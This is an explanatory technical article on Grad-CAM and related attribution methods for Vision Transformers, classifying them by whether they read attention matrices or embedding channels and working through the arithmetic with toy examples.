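# Classifying attribution methods by the tensor they read: attention maps and embedding channels

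## Transformers, heatmaps and the two kinds of tensor

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to one output of a model. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small squares of the image, and the output is usually the score for one class, such as "dog". The importance scores form a heatmap when laid out over the image. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) sort existing methods into three groups. Backpropagation-based methods typically use gradients with respect to the input, activation-based methods apply weights to numbers computed inside the network, and perturbation-based methods alter the input and record how the output changes.

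A transformer is a network that treats its input as a sequence of units called tokens. Attribution methods that use numbers from inside a transformer can read two kinds of tensor (an array of numbers with one or more axes). Attention matrices hold the weights with which tokens draw on one another, and embedding matrices hold a description of each token. Attention-map methods compute their scores over attention matrices, and embedding-channel methods compute theirs over embedding matrices. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose taxonomy in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* is the fullest account of these choices, call embedding-channel methods token-feature methods. Both kinds of method can produce heatmaps of the same size, and both can go by the same name, but the numbers behind their heatmaps mean different things.

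### One image through ViT-B/16

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible and named the result the Vision Transformer, or ViT. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size, with 12 layers, about 86 million parameters and image patches of 16×16 pixels.

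Given a 224 × 224 pixel color photograph of a dog, for example, the network cuts it into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector of D = 768 numbers, the patch's token embedding. D happens to equal the number of color values at this model size. The network places a class token before the 196 patch tokens. This is an extra learned vector that starts out the same for every image, and the model later computes its prediction from it. The network then adds a learned position embedding to every token, since nothing else in the input indicates where a patch was in the picture.

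The result is a matrix with 197 rows and 768 columns. Each row is a token, and each column is an embedding channel, which is one coordinate taken across all tokens. Each layer changes the values in the matrix but keeps its shape.

Every layer updates the matrix in two steps. Self-attention first moves information between tokens. A small two-layer network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each token separately.

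### The attention matrix and the embedding matrix

Self-attention runs in 12 parallel heads. Within one head, three learned linear maps turn each token's embedding into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of d = 768/12 = 64 numbers. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* serve only to set a weight: their dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The value is the content that token *j* passes on. Stacking the queries into a matrix Q and the keys into a matrix K, each 197 by 64, gives the attention matrix of the head:

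A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The softmax acts on each row, making its entries positive and their sum one. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance one, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d, here 8, brings the variance back to one. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the products this way because they suspected that large ones push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

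The attention matrix A has one row and one column per token, so it is 197 by 197 and has 38,809 entries. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so one image produces 144 of these matrices, with about 5.6 million entries in total. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of all value vectors, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. The layer then concatenates the 12 heads' outputs, which restores the width of 768, and multiplies the result by a learned output matrix.

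Each entry in an attention map describes a pair of tokens and lies between zero and one. Suppose that in some head the entry in the class token's row and the column of patch 87 (seventh row of the image grid, third column) is 0.12. Patch 87's value vector then enters the class token's weighted sum with a weight of 12%, about 24 times the 1/197 that an even spread would give it. An embedding entry describes only one token, has no fixed range and can be negative. If channel 300 of patch 87's embedding is 1.7, a reader can't tell what that value means without studying what later layers do with the channel.

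The two kinds of tensor also play separate parts in the computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of small language models, describes attention heads as moving information and points out that the choice of source tokens is separable from the choice of what to move. The attention matrix determines the source tokens, while the value and output matrices, acting on each token's vector, determine what is moved. A large attention entry can therefore have almost no effect if the corresponding value vector is close to zero or if later layers ignore the information moved.

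### From the residual stream to a class score

Neither the attention step nor the MLP step replaces a token's embedding. Each adds its output to what was there before:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z)), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The row for patch 87 therefore still contains the embedding of that patch's pixels as one term of the sum. It also contains whatever attention has brought in from other patches, and there may be more of this in deeper layers. Heatmaps can therefore use a row's position in the matrix as a reasonable but imperfect guide to position in the image.

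LN in these formulas is layer normalization, which *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced to stabilize and speed up training. In a ViT it works on each token separately, so it mixes nothing between tokens. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the token's 768 numbers and rescales each number xₖ to gₖ(xₖ − μ)/σ + bₖ, where the gain gₖ and bias bₖ are learned for each channel. With gains of one and biases of zero, the toy tokens (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), because the operation removes a token's overall scale.

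After the twelfth layer, the network normalizes the class token once more and passes it to a linear layer called the classification head. For each class *c*, the head multiplies the token's 768 numbers by 768 learned weights, then adds the products and a constant to get the class score y. A softmax can then turn the scores of all classes into probabilities. The head doesn't use the 196 patch tokens that leave the last layer, so the patches can affect y only through information that attention has already passed to the class token.

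### Gradients as sensitivities

The gradient of the class score with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes and all others in the same tensor stay fixed. If the gradient with respect to a channel value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reasoning that most later methods use. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, its weights would measure how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. When they generated images to match a class, they preferred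 the raw class score to the softmax probability, because a drop in the score for "cat" can be enough to raise the probability of "dog".

One backward pass computes a derivative for every intermediate number, so each tensor has a gradient of the same shape. The gradient is 197 by 768 for the embeddings at a given depth and 197 by 197 for each attention matrix. A derivative measures sensitivity rather than contribution and can be large even where the value is zero, so many methods multiply the gradient by the value. The derivative for an attention entry also describes a change that cannot occur when the network runs, because the softmax makes each row sum to one and no entry can change alone.

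### Grad-CAM in a convolutional network

Grad-CAM combines values and gradients in this way. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wrote it for convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. The responses of one filter form a two-dimensional grid, a feature map, and a layer with many filters yields a stack of such maps, one per channel. Call the map of channel *k* Aᵏ (a feature map, not to be confused with the attention matrix A) and let Z be the number of positions in it. The method first averages the gradient over all positions, so that each channel gets one weight:

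αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Pooled weighting means averaging gradients over positions before using them. A toy layer with two channels and a 2-by-2 grid of positions shows the arithmetic.

| Position | Channel 1: value | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: value | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
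|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.3 for channel 1 and −0.2 for channel 2, and these averages are the channel weights. At the bottom left, the weighted sum is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. Pooling discards how the gradients vary by position. At the top right, the gradient for channel 2 is zero, so the score was locally insensitive to that channel there, but the position still receives −0.6 because the channel's average gradient is negative.

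Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the score of the class in question. Positions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and without the ReLU their maps localized objects less well. They take the feature maps from the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail, which the later fully connected layers lose. In VGG, a widely used convolutional network, that layer gives a 14 by 14 map, which Grad-CAM users then enlarge to the size of the image.

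Some networks average each final feature map over all positions and feed the averages to a linear classifier. In these networks, the Grad-CAM weights equal the classifier's weights up to a constant factor, and the map before the ReLU splits the class score, apart from the classifier's bias, exactly into one share per position. This method is called class activation mapping (CAM), and Grad-CAM extends it to networks where the split is not exact.

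### Why a transformer has no obvious feature map

The formula needs an array with two spatial axes and a channel axis, which a convolutional layer produces. In a ViT, Wall and colleagues write, "there is no single equivalent object", and several places in the transformer block can supply a substitute.

The embedding matrix can fill the role once the class token is dropped, the remaining 196 rows are folded back into the 14 by 14 grid, and the 768 embedding channels are treated as filters. An attention matrix can fill it too, but it fits less well because both of its axes run over tokens and neither runs over channels. A common solution keeps only the class token's row, which holds one weight for each patch, and folds it into a 14 by 14 grid. The 12 heads of a layer then yield 12 grids, and the heads stand in for the channels. The same two lines of algebra therefore average and sum different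 quantities.

Wall and colleagues see a fundamental mismatch here, because Grad-CAM assumes that each channel encodes its own visual pattern. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to doubt that embedding channels do. They argue, setting layer normalization aside, that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that one could rotate its coordinates, together with all the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. A single embedding channel therefore need not mean anything, which makes the individual channel weights hard to interpret. The heatmap is less affected, because before the ReLU a token's Grad-CAM score is the dot product of its embedding with the averaged gradient. A rotation turns both vectors together, so this weighted sum of channels stays the same.

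A more important difference is how the model computes its score. According to Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the CAM family assumes that spatial features contribute linearly to the class score through averaging. ViT-B/16 takes its score from the class token alone, so the patch tokens at the very end of the network have zero gradient, and Grad-CAM applied there would return an empty map. Users have to choose an earlier point, without an exact decomposition of the score to guide the choice.

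### Two ways to test a heatmap

Nobody has a list of the correct scores against which to check a heatmap, so researchers rely on indirect tests, mostly of two types.

Faithfulness tests measure whether the scores match the model's behavior. The tester removes the highest-scoring parts first and tracks the class output, which should fall quickly if the heatmap is right. *RISE* (2018) sets pixels to zero in that order and measures the area under the output curve, where a smaller area is better. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches of a ViT one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and reports the difference between the two areas. The results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine different fillings and found the ranking of methods by deletion too unstable to trust for both a ViT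 and a convolutional network.

Localization tests measure whether the scores fall on the object. In the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a heatmap counts as a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the target class, and the result is the share of hits. An energy-based version measures the share of the total score that lies inside the object's outline. Both tests need human annotations of where the object is, and they are valid only if the model relies on the object. If a classifier recognizes a boat by the water around it, a heatmap that correctly highlights the water will fail a localization test even though it passes a faithfulness test.

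## Sorting methods by the tensor they read

Wall and colleagues identify six tensors in a transformer layer (or block) that can replace Grad-CAM's feature map, and number them F1 to F6 in the order the block computes them. They then divide methods by whether the scores come from attention entries or embedding channels.

### Six tensors in one block

Let X be the embedding matrix that enters the block. Q, K and d are defined as before, and V holds one head's value vectors. After the attention step, the embedding matrix is R = X + Concat(heads)W, where W is the learned output matrix. LN₁ and LN₂ are the layer normalizations before attention and before the MLP, respectively.

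| Point | Formula | Shape in ViT-B/16 | Meaning of one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | LN₁(X) | 197 × 768 | One channel of a token, normalized before attention |
| F2 | softmax(QKᵀ/√d) | 197 × 197 per head | The weight one token gives another |
| F3 | F2 · V | 197 × 64 per head | One channel of the mixture of values that a token collects |
| F4 | LN₂(R) | 197 × 768 | One channel of a token after attention, normalized for the MLP |
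| F5 | MLP(F4) | 197 × 768 | The amount the MLP adds to one channel of a token |
| F6 | R + F5 | 197 × 768 | One channel of a token as it leaves the block |

F6 is also the input X of the next block, so F1 in block 8 is just F6 in block 7 after normalization.

The list omits R, the value vectors and the attention scores before the softmax. Wall and colleagues define R but leave it unnumbered because they think it resembles a deep residual representation in a convolutional network more than an activation map. The same objection applies to F6, which they do number.

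In the last block, most of the six tensors are useless for Grad-CAM with weights averaged over patches. Nothing passes from the patches to the class token after the attention step, so the patch rows of F3, F4, F5 and F6 have zero gradient. The patch rows of F2 also have zero gradient, because they only determine what the patches themselves collect. Gradients remain in the patch rows of F1, which supply keys and values to the class token, and in the class token's row of F2. This explains why F1 of the last block is a common default for a ViT. Gildenblat and contributors (2021), who document the software library pytorch-grad-cam in *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, suggest this location, and Nishankar and colleagues use it in their benchmark.

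### Attention entries or embedding channels

F1, F4, F5 and F6 hold embedding channels, and F2 holds attention entries. Wall and colleagues write that in attention-map methods "the attribution is computed over attention entries rather than over embedding channels".

With F1, a patch's score comes from its own row of 768 numbers, whereas with F2 it comes from entries that pair the patch with other tokens. F2 therefore requires the user to choose which other token to use. In an image classifier, this is usually the class token. In a model that connects text with images, it can be a word, and a different word may give a different heatmap.

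Of the 13 published adaptations that Wall and colleagues examine in detail, six use token features and seven use attention maps. None clearly uses F3, which is harder to classify. F3 comes out of the attention module, and their formulas handle it together with F2 because both have one matrix per head. But its columns are channels, and a patch's score is a weighted sum over them, so F3 belongs with the embedding-channel methods. Having several heads also means choosing whether to add them before or after the ReLU. If one head gives a patch −3 and another gives it 2, adding before the ReLU produces 0, while adding after it produces 2.

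### A procedure for placing a method

Wall and colleagues list the details that authors should report when they apply Grad-CAM to a ViT. Most of the list condenses into four steps that a reader can apply to any method:

1. Identify the tensor and its block. Names such as "feature map" or "activation" do not settle the matter, but the shape usually does. Two token axes indicate attention entries, and one token axis with one channel axis indicates embedding channels.
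2. Follow every axis to the end of the calculation. For tokens, channels, heads and blocks, note whether the method averages, sums, selects one position or keeps the axis. The patch axis has to survive.
3. Find the gradient target, if the method uses gradients. It may be a class score, a probability after the softmax, an image-text matching score or a loss.
4. Determine how each patch gets its final number. It may be an entry in the class token's row, a sum over the patch's own channels, or a change in the output after someone alters the patch's token. Check also that the class token is gone before the scores go into the image grid.

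*Principles of Visual Tokens for Efficient Video Understanding* (Hao et al., 2025) uses MLP activations from the final blocks of a video transformer. According to Wall and colleagues, the method averages the gradient of the correct class's score over all positions in space and time to get one weight per channel. It then sums the weighted channels and applies a ReLU to get one score per token. This makes it an embedding-channel method with pooled weighting. Only the extraction point is slightly uncertain. It is F5 if the activations come directly from the MLP and F6 if they come after the residual addition.

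The second step can reveal an incomplete formula. In a paper on classifying lung nodules, Xue and colleagues (2025) average gradients over channels instead of tokens, which gives one weight *w* per token. As Wall and colleagues transcribe it, the map is then ReLU(Σₓ wₓAˣ), where Aˣ is the feature vector of token *x*. Summing over *x* removes the token axis and leaves one number per channel, and channels have no location in the image. The software that produced the published heatmaps presumably computes something else, which can't be determined from the formula.

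The gradient target also affects what the gradient's sign means. *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models* (Luo et al., 2024) differentiates a loss for the label "matching". In Wall and colleagues' transcription, the method keeps only positive gradients and multiplies them by the attention map. Where the gradient is positive, more attention would increase the loss and make the match worse. Taken literally, the formula therefore keeps evidence against the match, so anyone reproducing the method needs to know whether the code reverses the sign.

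### The weighting is a separate choice

Wall and colleagues observe that token-feature methods usually average gradients into one weight per channel, while attention-based methods often multiply each entry by its own gradient. This fairly describes the papers they reviewed, but they sometimes write as if the choice of tensor determined the weighting.

Wall and colleagues' own material contains counterexamples in both directions. To guide adversarial attacks on ViTs, Ming and colleagues (2024) use a Grad-CAM-like score that weights embeddings entrywise, multiplying each number in a token-feature tensor by its own gradient and then summing over channels. For models that connect text and images, Wall and colleagues give a formula that weights attention by pooled gradients, averaged along one row of each attention matrix.

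Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) provide another example of pooled attention in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The best Grad-CAM baseline they found for comparison with their own method uses the class token's row in the last attention layer and treats the heads as channels. Wall and colleagues consider the treatment of the heads underspecified, but the appendix to the 2020 paper specifies it.

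Methods exist for every combination of the two tensors and the four ways of setting weights. Among those that read attention maps, attention rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers and needs no gradient. Grad-SAM, described in the survey *Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Kashefi, Barekatain et al., 2023), multiplies attention entries by their positive gradients. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb et al., 2023) scales down the attention scores for one token at a time and measures the change in the model's loss.

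For embedding channels, pytorch-grad-cam can apply all four weightings to the same F1 tensor. EigenCAM takes the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. Grad-CAM pools the gradients, while HiResCAM uses them entry by entry. AblationCAM sets channels to zero and measures how far the output drops.

| Tensor | No gradient | Pooled gradient | Entrywise gradient | Perturbation |
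|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entries | Attention rollout | Grad-CAM baseline of Chefer and colleagues | Grad-SAM | AtMan |
| Embedding channels | EigenCAM | Grad-CAM in pytorch-grad-cam | HiResCAM | AblationCAM |

AtMan changes the scores before the softmax, one step before F2, but it still belongs in the attention row because those scores also describe pairs of tokens. The perturbation column includes changes made in other places too. Score-CAM, another method in the library, combines embedding channels but perturbs pixels. It masks the input image with activation maps and takes its channel weights from the resulting outputs.

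A user can choose the tensor and the weighting separately, but the same weighting acts differently on each tensor. Pooling over the patches gives 768 weights for F1, one per channel, but only 12 for the class token's row of F2, one per head.

The sign of the activations also matters. LayerCAM weights activations by positive gradients only, while the library's GradCAMElementWise variant multiplies activations by gradients and then discards negative products. If an embedding channel has the value −2 and the gradient −0.5, GradCAMElementWise keeps the product, 1, but LayerCAM gives the channel zero weight because the gradient is negative. Both methods give the same result for attention entries, which are never negative.

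Wall and colleagues also describe a variant that takes each channel's weight from the class token's gradient alone, without averaging over patches. This variant is the closest to pooled weighting because the weights are the same for every patch. It avoids a blank map at F6 in the last block, but the patch embeddings there can no longer affect the class score. The heatmap therefore measures resemblance rather than influence, showing how far each patch's embedding points in a direction that would raise the score if the class token moved that way.

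### Checking the scheme against the architecture

Wall and colleagues write that F1 does not take relationships between patches or global context into account because it comes before attention, but this is true only in the first block. In block 12, where pytorch-grad-cam users normally extract F1, every patch row has already been through 11 rounds of attention. Wall and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that repeated attention mixes information as depth increases, so the error is limited to their description of F1.

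Their suggestion that F4, F5 and F6 may preserve location less well than earlier token representations needs the same qualification, because F4 in block 3 follows three rounds of attention, while F1 in block 12 follows 11. A paper that reports "F1" without the block number omits most of the information about mixing.

Equation 9 of the paper has a more basic problem. Equation 8 takes the class token's row from F2 and removes the class token's own column, which leaves 196 weights, one per patch. Equation 9 is meant to do the same with F3, but the class token's row there contains 64 channels of a single token and has no patch axis, so it cannot yield a heatmap. Software might display the 64 numbers as an 8 by 8 square without an error, but positions in that square would not correspond to positions in the photograph. The fix is to keep the 196 patch rows of F3 and sum over channels, as Wall and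 colleagues do elsewhere in the paper.

Their general formula for pooled weights also fits F2 badly, because it averages gradients over the patch rows, which all have zero gradient in the last block of a standard ViT. A heatmap of the class token's row needs that row's gradients, averaged over its patch entries, as in their formulas for text and images.

Some methods fall outside both branches. Occlusion slides a gray or blank square across the image and records how far the class probability drops at each position. It uses no tensor from inside the network, so it would work unchanged on a model without attention or embeddings. Input gradients require a backward pass through the network, but they assign scores to pixels.

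Input-gradient methods differ little from embedding-channel methods, however. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, 2024) writes the Input×Gradient score of a location as the sum over its channels of each value times its gradient. Entrywise weighting of embeddings applies the same formula one step further into the network.

In a ViT, the difference can be worked out exactly. Let x be the 768 color values of a patch and E the learned linear map, so that the patch's first embedding is z = Ex + p, where p contains the position embedding and any constant term. If g is the gradient of the class score with respect to z, the chain rule gives Eᵀg as the gradient with respect to the pixels. The two scores are then:

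Input×Gradient, summed over the patch: x · Eᵀg = (Ex) · g

Entrywise weighting of the first embedding: z · g = (Ex) · g + p · g

The embedding score therefore depends on the patch's position, through the term p · g, as well as on its appearance. A black patch whose color values are all zero gets a score of zero from Input×Gradient, but its embedding score can still be positive or negative.

### Comparison with sorting by mechanism

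Most earlier classifications group methods by how they obtain their scores, and the number of groups varies. Deiseroth and colleagues divide most methods into perturbation and gradient analysis. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses gradient-based, attention-based and perturbation-based classes, and Nishankar and colleagues add the CAM family as a fourth. Kashefi and colleagues use five groups, which also cover pruning and models designed to be explainable. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) covers only CAM-style methods and sorts 57 papers into eight categories.

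The tensor distinction gives a clear place to only three of the 13 methods in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use embedding channels, and attention rollout uses attention entries. Nine other methods, six based on input gradients and three on perturbing the input, assign scores directly to the input and belong to neither branch. The remaining method, AttnLRP, passes relevance backward through both the attention matrices and the value vectors, so it does not fit in a single branch. Wall and colleagues designed their taxonomy for adaptations of Grad-CAM, and it would be a poor guide to attribution methods in general.

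Sorting by mechanism is more useful for predicting how much memory and compute a method needs and which models it can run on. Deiseroth and colleagues report that backpropagation uses almost twice as much graphics memory as the forward pass. Perturbation avoids this but needs many forward passes, and even AtMan in its basic form needs one for each token. Attention-based methods need little compute, but the model must have suitable attention matrices. Of the seven transformer models in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, only ViT-B/16 has a global attention matrix with a class token, so they could not run rollout on the other six. Each mechanism also has typical weaknesses. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* lists saturated or vanishing gradients for gradient-based methods and attention weights that do not reflect causal relevance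 for attention-based methods.

Knowing a method's mechanism helps much less in interpreting its scores than knowing which tensor it reads. The baseline of Chefer and colleagues and the default in pytorch-grad-cam are both gradient-based and called Grad-CAM, but the first weights attention entries and the second weights embedding channels. Kashefi and colleagues list Grad-CAM among common attribution methods and Grad-SAM among attention-based ones. This puts Grad-SAM and the attention version of Grad-CAM in different categories, although both multiply attention by gradients and differ mainly in whether they average the gradients first.

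AtMan is hard to classify by mechanism for a similar reason. Deiseroth and colleagues describe perturbation methods as treating the model as a black box, but AtMan, their own method, alters attention scores in every layer. It is useful to label it both as a perturbation method, for its mechanism, and as an attention-map method, for the tensor it reads.

Eshghi and colleagues recognize that attribution in transformers requires a choice of what to follow, and they list four options: attention weights, relevance propagation, attention from the class token to patches, and learned prompt attention. The list omits embedding channels, even though the most familiar software uses them by default. A reader who relied on it could easily assume that any Grad-CAM heatmap of a ViT shows attention.

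Sorting by mechanism and sorting by tensor work best as separate axes, and the table of eight methods lists mechanisms in its columns and tensors in its rows. This layout helps explain why two heatmaps with the same name disagree. Heatmaps in different rows measure different tensors, while heatmaps in the same row but different columns weight the same tensor differently.

### No best tensor

Wall and colleagues call their taxonomy "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and do not name a best tensor. To illustrate the range of choices, they ran ViT-B/16 on one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Six tensors with two weightings each, plus raw attention, gave 13 maps per block and 156 over the 12 blocks. Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last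 block.

A single photograph cannot establish a ranking, and Wall and colleagues do not present the exercise as a benchmark. They also did not test whether any of the maps were faithful to the model. They point out that even when a paper specifies its version of Grad-CAM in full mathematical detail, that version can still produce poor explanations.

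## One attention head scored in four ways

An attention head with three patches is small enough to work out by hand, and it is enough to make common scoring rules disagree about which patch matters most. Suppose that a class token attends to three patches with weights a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and that each value vector has two channels instead of the 64 in ViT-B/16. With value vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the head's output is:

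o = 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) + 0.1 × (3, 1) = (0.9, 0.7)

Let the gradient of the class score with respect to this output be g = (1, 2).

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | |
| Raw attention | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Attention times its own gradient | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Pooled weighting over attention entries | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 10/3 |
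| Pooled weighting over value channels | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 10/3 |

Patch 1 ranks first under raw attention and under pooled weighting of attention entries. Patch 2 ranks first when each entry is weighted by its own gradient. Pooled weighting over the value channels ranks patch 3 first and reverses the raw attention order. The model, image and gradient target are the same in every row.

### Entrywise scores from attention and from values

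The head's output is o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, and a small change in o changes the class score by the dot product of g with that change. If aⱼ rises by a small amount δ, the output moves by δvⱼ and the class score by δ(g · vⱼ). If vⱼ moves by a small vector Δ, the output moves by aⱼΔ and the class score by aⱼ(g · Δ). The two gradients are therefore:

- for the attention entry aⱼ, the number g · vⱼ
- for the value vector vⱼ, the vector aⱼg

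In the example, the attention gradients are 1, 4 and 5. Entrywise weighting of the attention gives aⱼ × (g · vⱼ). Entrywise weighting of the values, summed over channels, gives vⱼ · (aⱼg), which is the same number. For patch 2, the attention calculation is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the value calculation is 0 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The scores add up to g · o because Σⱼ aⱼ(g · vⱼ) = g · Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. In the example, this total is 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3.

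*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) contains the central step of this proof, that the gradient of an attention entry equals g · vⱼ. The paper critiques the method in *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which weights value vectors by the gradient at the head's output. Cui and Fan rebuilt that method from attention gradients and compared the two versions on 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 samples from MS COCO, a collection of captioned images. The results matched except for small differences, which they attributed to rounding, randomness and implementation details.

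They conclude that methods based on intermediate features are an equivalent variant of attention-based methods. That is too broad, since the identity holds only for the value vectors and attention entries of the same head. The F1 tensor that pytorch-grad-cam users normally choose supplies queries and keys as well as values, so its gradient contains further terms.

The identity must also account for other tokens, because every token in the sequence can read patch *j*'s value vector, not just the class token. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradient of vⱼ for a training loss as Σᵢ aᵢⱼgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at token *i*'s output. The same algebra holds for a class score. The value score of patch *j* therefore equals the sum of column *j* of attention times gradient. In the last block of a standard ViT, only the class token's row has a gradient,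 so the sum is that row's entry. In earlier blocks, other rows usually contribute too. If another token gave patch 3 a weight of 0.5 and had an output gradient of (1, 0), the value score of patch 3 would rise by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, to 2.0, while the class token's entry would stay at 0.5.

Because the two heatmaps contain the same products, adding them would count the head's contribution twice, for a total of 4.6. AttnLRP avoids this because its rule for a product of two matrices gives half the credit to each, according to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Here, multiplying each output channel's value by its gradient gives 0.9 and 1.4. If these are the amounts to be divided, the attention entries receive 0.3, 0.6 and 0.25, and the value vectors receive the same three amounts.

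### What pooling removes

Pooled weighting over attention entries replaces the three gradients 1, 4 and 5 with their average, 10/3, and multiplies each attention weight by it. Differences between the value vectors no longer affect the patches' relative scores, and the map is the same as entrywise weighting would give if every patch had g · vⱼ = 10/3. With a single head, pooling keeps the patches in the order of their attention weights unless the average gradient is negative, in which case every score is zero or negative and the ReLU leaves a blank map.

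Pooled weighting over value channels averages the vectors aⱼg over the patches. The attention weights sum to one, so the average is g/3 = (1/3, 2/3) however the attention is spread, and each patch scores (g · vⱼ)/3. Entrywise weighting would give the same scores if the head attended equally to all three patches. Swapping the weights of patches 1 and 3 would leave the map unchanged as long as g stayed the same, even though patch 3 would contribute six times as much to the class token as before.

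The two pooled maps have the same total, 10/3, which is the plain average of g · vⱼ. The entrywise total of 2.3 is the attention-weighted average, which is lower because the head attends most to patch 1, which has the smallest g · vⱼ. In a real ViT, the class token also attends to itself, so the patch weights sum to less than one, and the patches' entrywise scores add up to g · o minus the class token's own share.

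The attention gradients 1, 4 and 5 are three times the pooled value scores, so a method that uses the attention gradient without multiplying it by attention ranks these patches in the same order as pooled weighting over value channels. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses such gradients after setting negative ones to zero. Although *LeGrad* reads the gradient of an attention map, its scores within one row of one head depend on the value vectors and not on how much attention each patch receives.

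Draelos and Carin (2020) made the general case against pooling in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, before most of the work on transformers. They proved that when a single linear layer follows the feature maps, entrywise scores add up exactly to the class score minus the bias. They then measured how far Grad-CAM differed from these entrywise scores on two convolutional networks and 20 object classes. The average distance per class ranged from 0.63 to 3.03.

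Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the objects' outlines slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. Draelos and Carin attribute this to pooling, which tends to spread the heatmap beyond the locations the network used. Their proof does not apply to a typical ViT, where normalization and an MLP come between the last attention head and the classifier.

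### A second head and the order of ReLU and summation

A second head has attention weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and attention gradients 4, −2 and 1. Its entrywise scores are 0.8, −1.0 and 0.3.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum, then ReLU | ReLU, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Patch 2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Patch 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Patch 2 ranks last if the heads are summed before the ReLU, but second if the ReLU comes first. The layer combines its heads through a linear output matrix, so their effects on the class score add up to a first approximation. Patch 2's score of 0.2 is therefore its net effect through both heads, while its score of 1.2 counts only the head in which it supports the class. Summing the heads first gives patch scores that total 2.4, which matches the two heads' combined g · o, while applying the ReLU first raises the total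 to 3.4.

Pooling can hide the conflict completely. The second head's gradients average 1, so weighting its attention entries by that average gives patch 2 a score of +0.5, even though more attention to patch 2 in that head would lower the class score.

The attention and value scores can also differ if the ReLU is applied before the channels are summed, because value channels, unlike attention weights, can be negative. If patch 3's value vector were (3, −1), its attention gradient would be 3 − 2 = 1 and its entrywise score 0.1. Applying the ReLU to each value channel's product would remove the −0.2 from the second channel and leave 0.3. Summing the channels first would give 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which matches the attention score.

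Many attention-map methods set negative values to zero before averaging over heads. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* keeps only positive products, and Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) suggest in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* that later methods may simply have copied this step.

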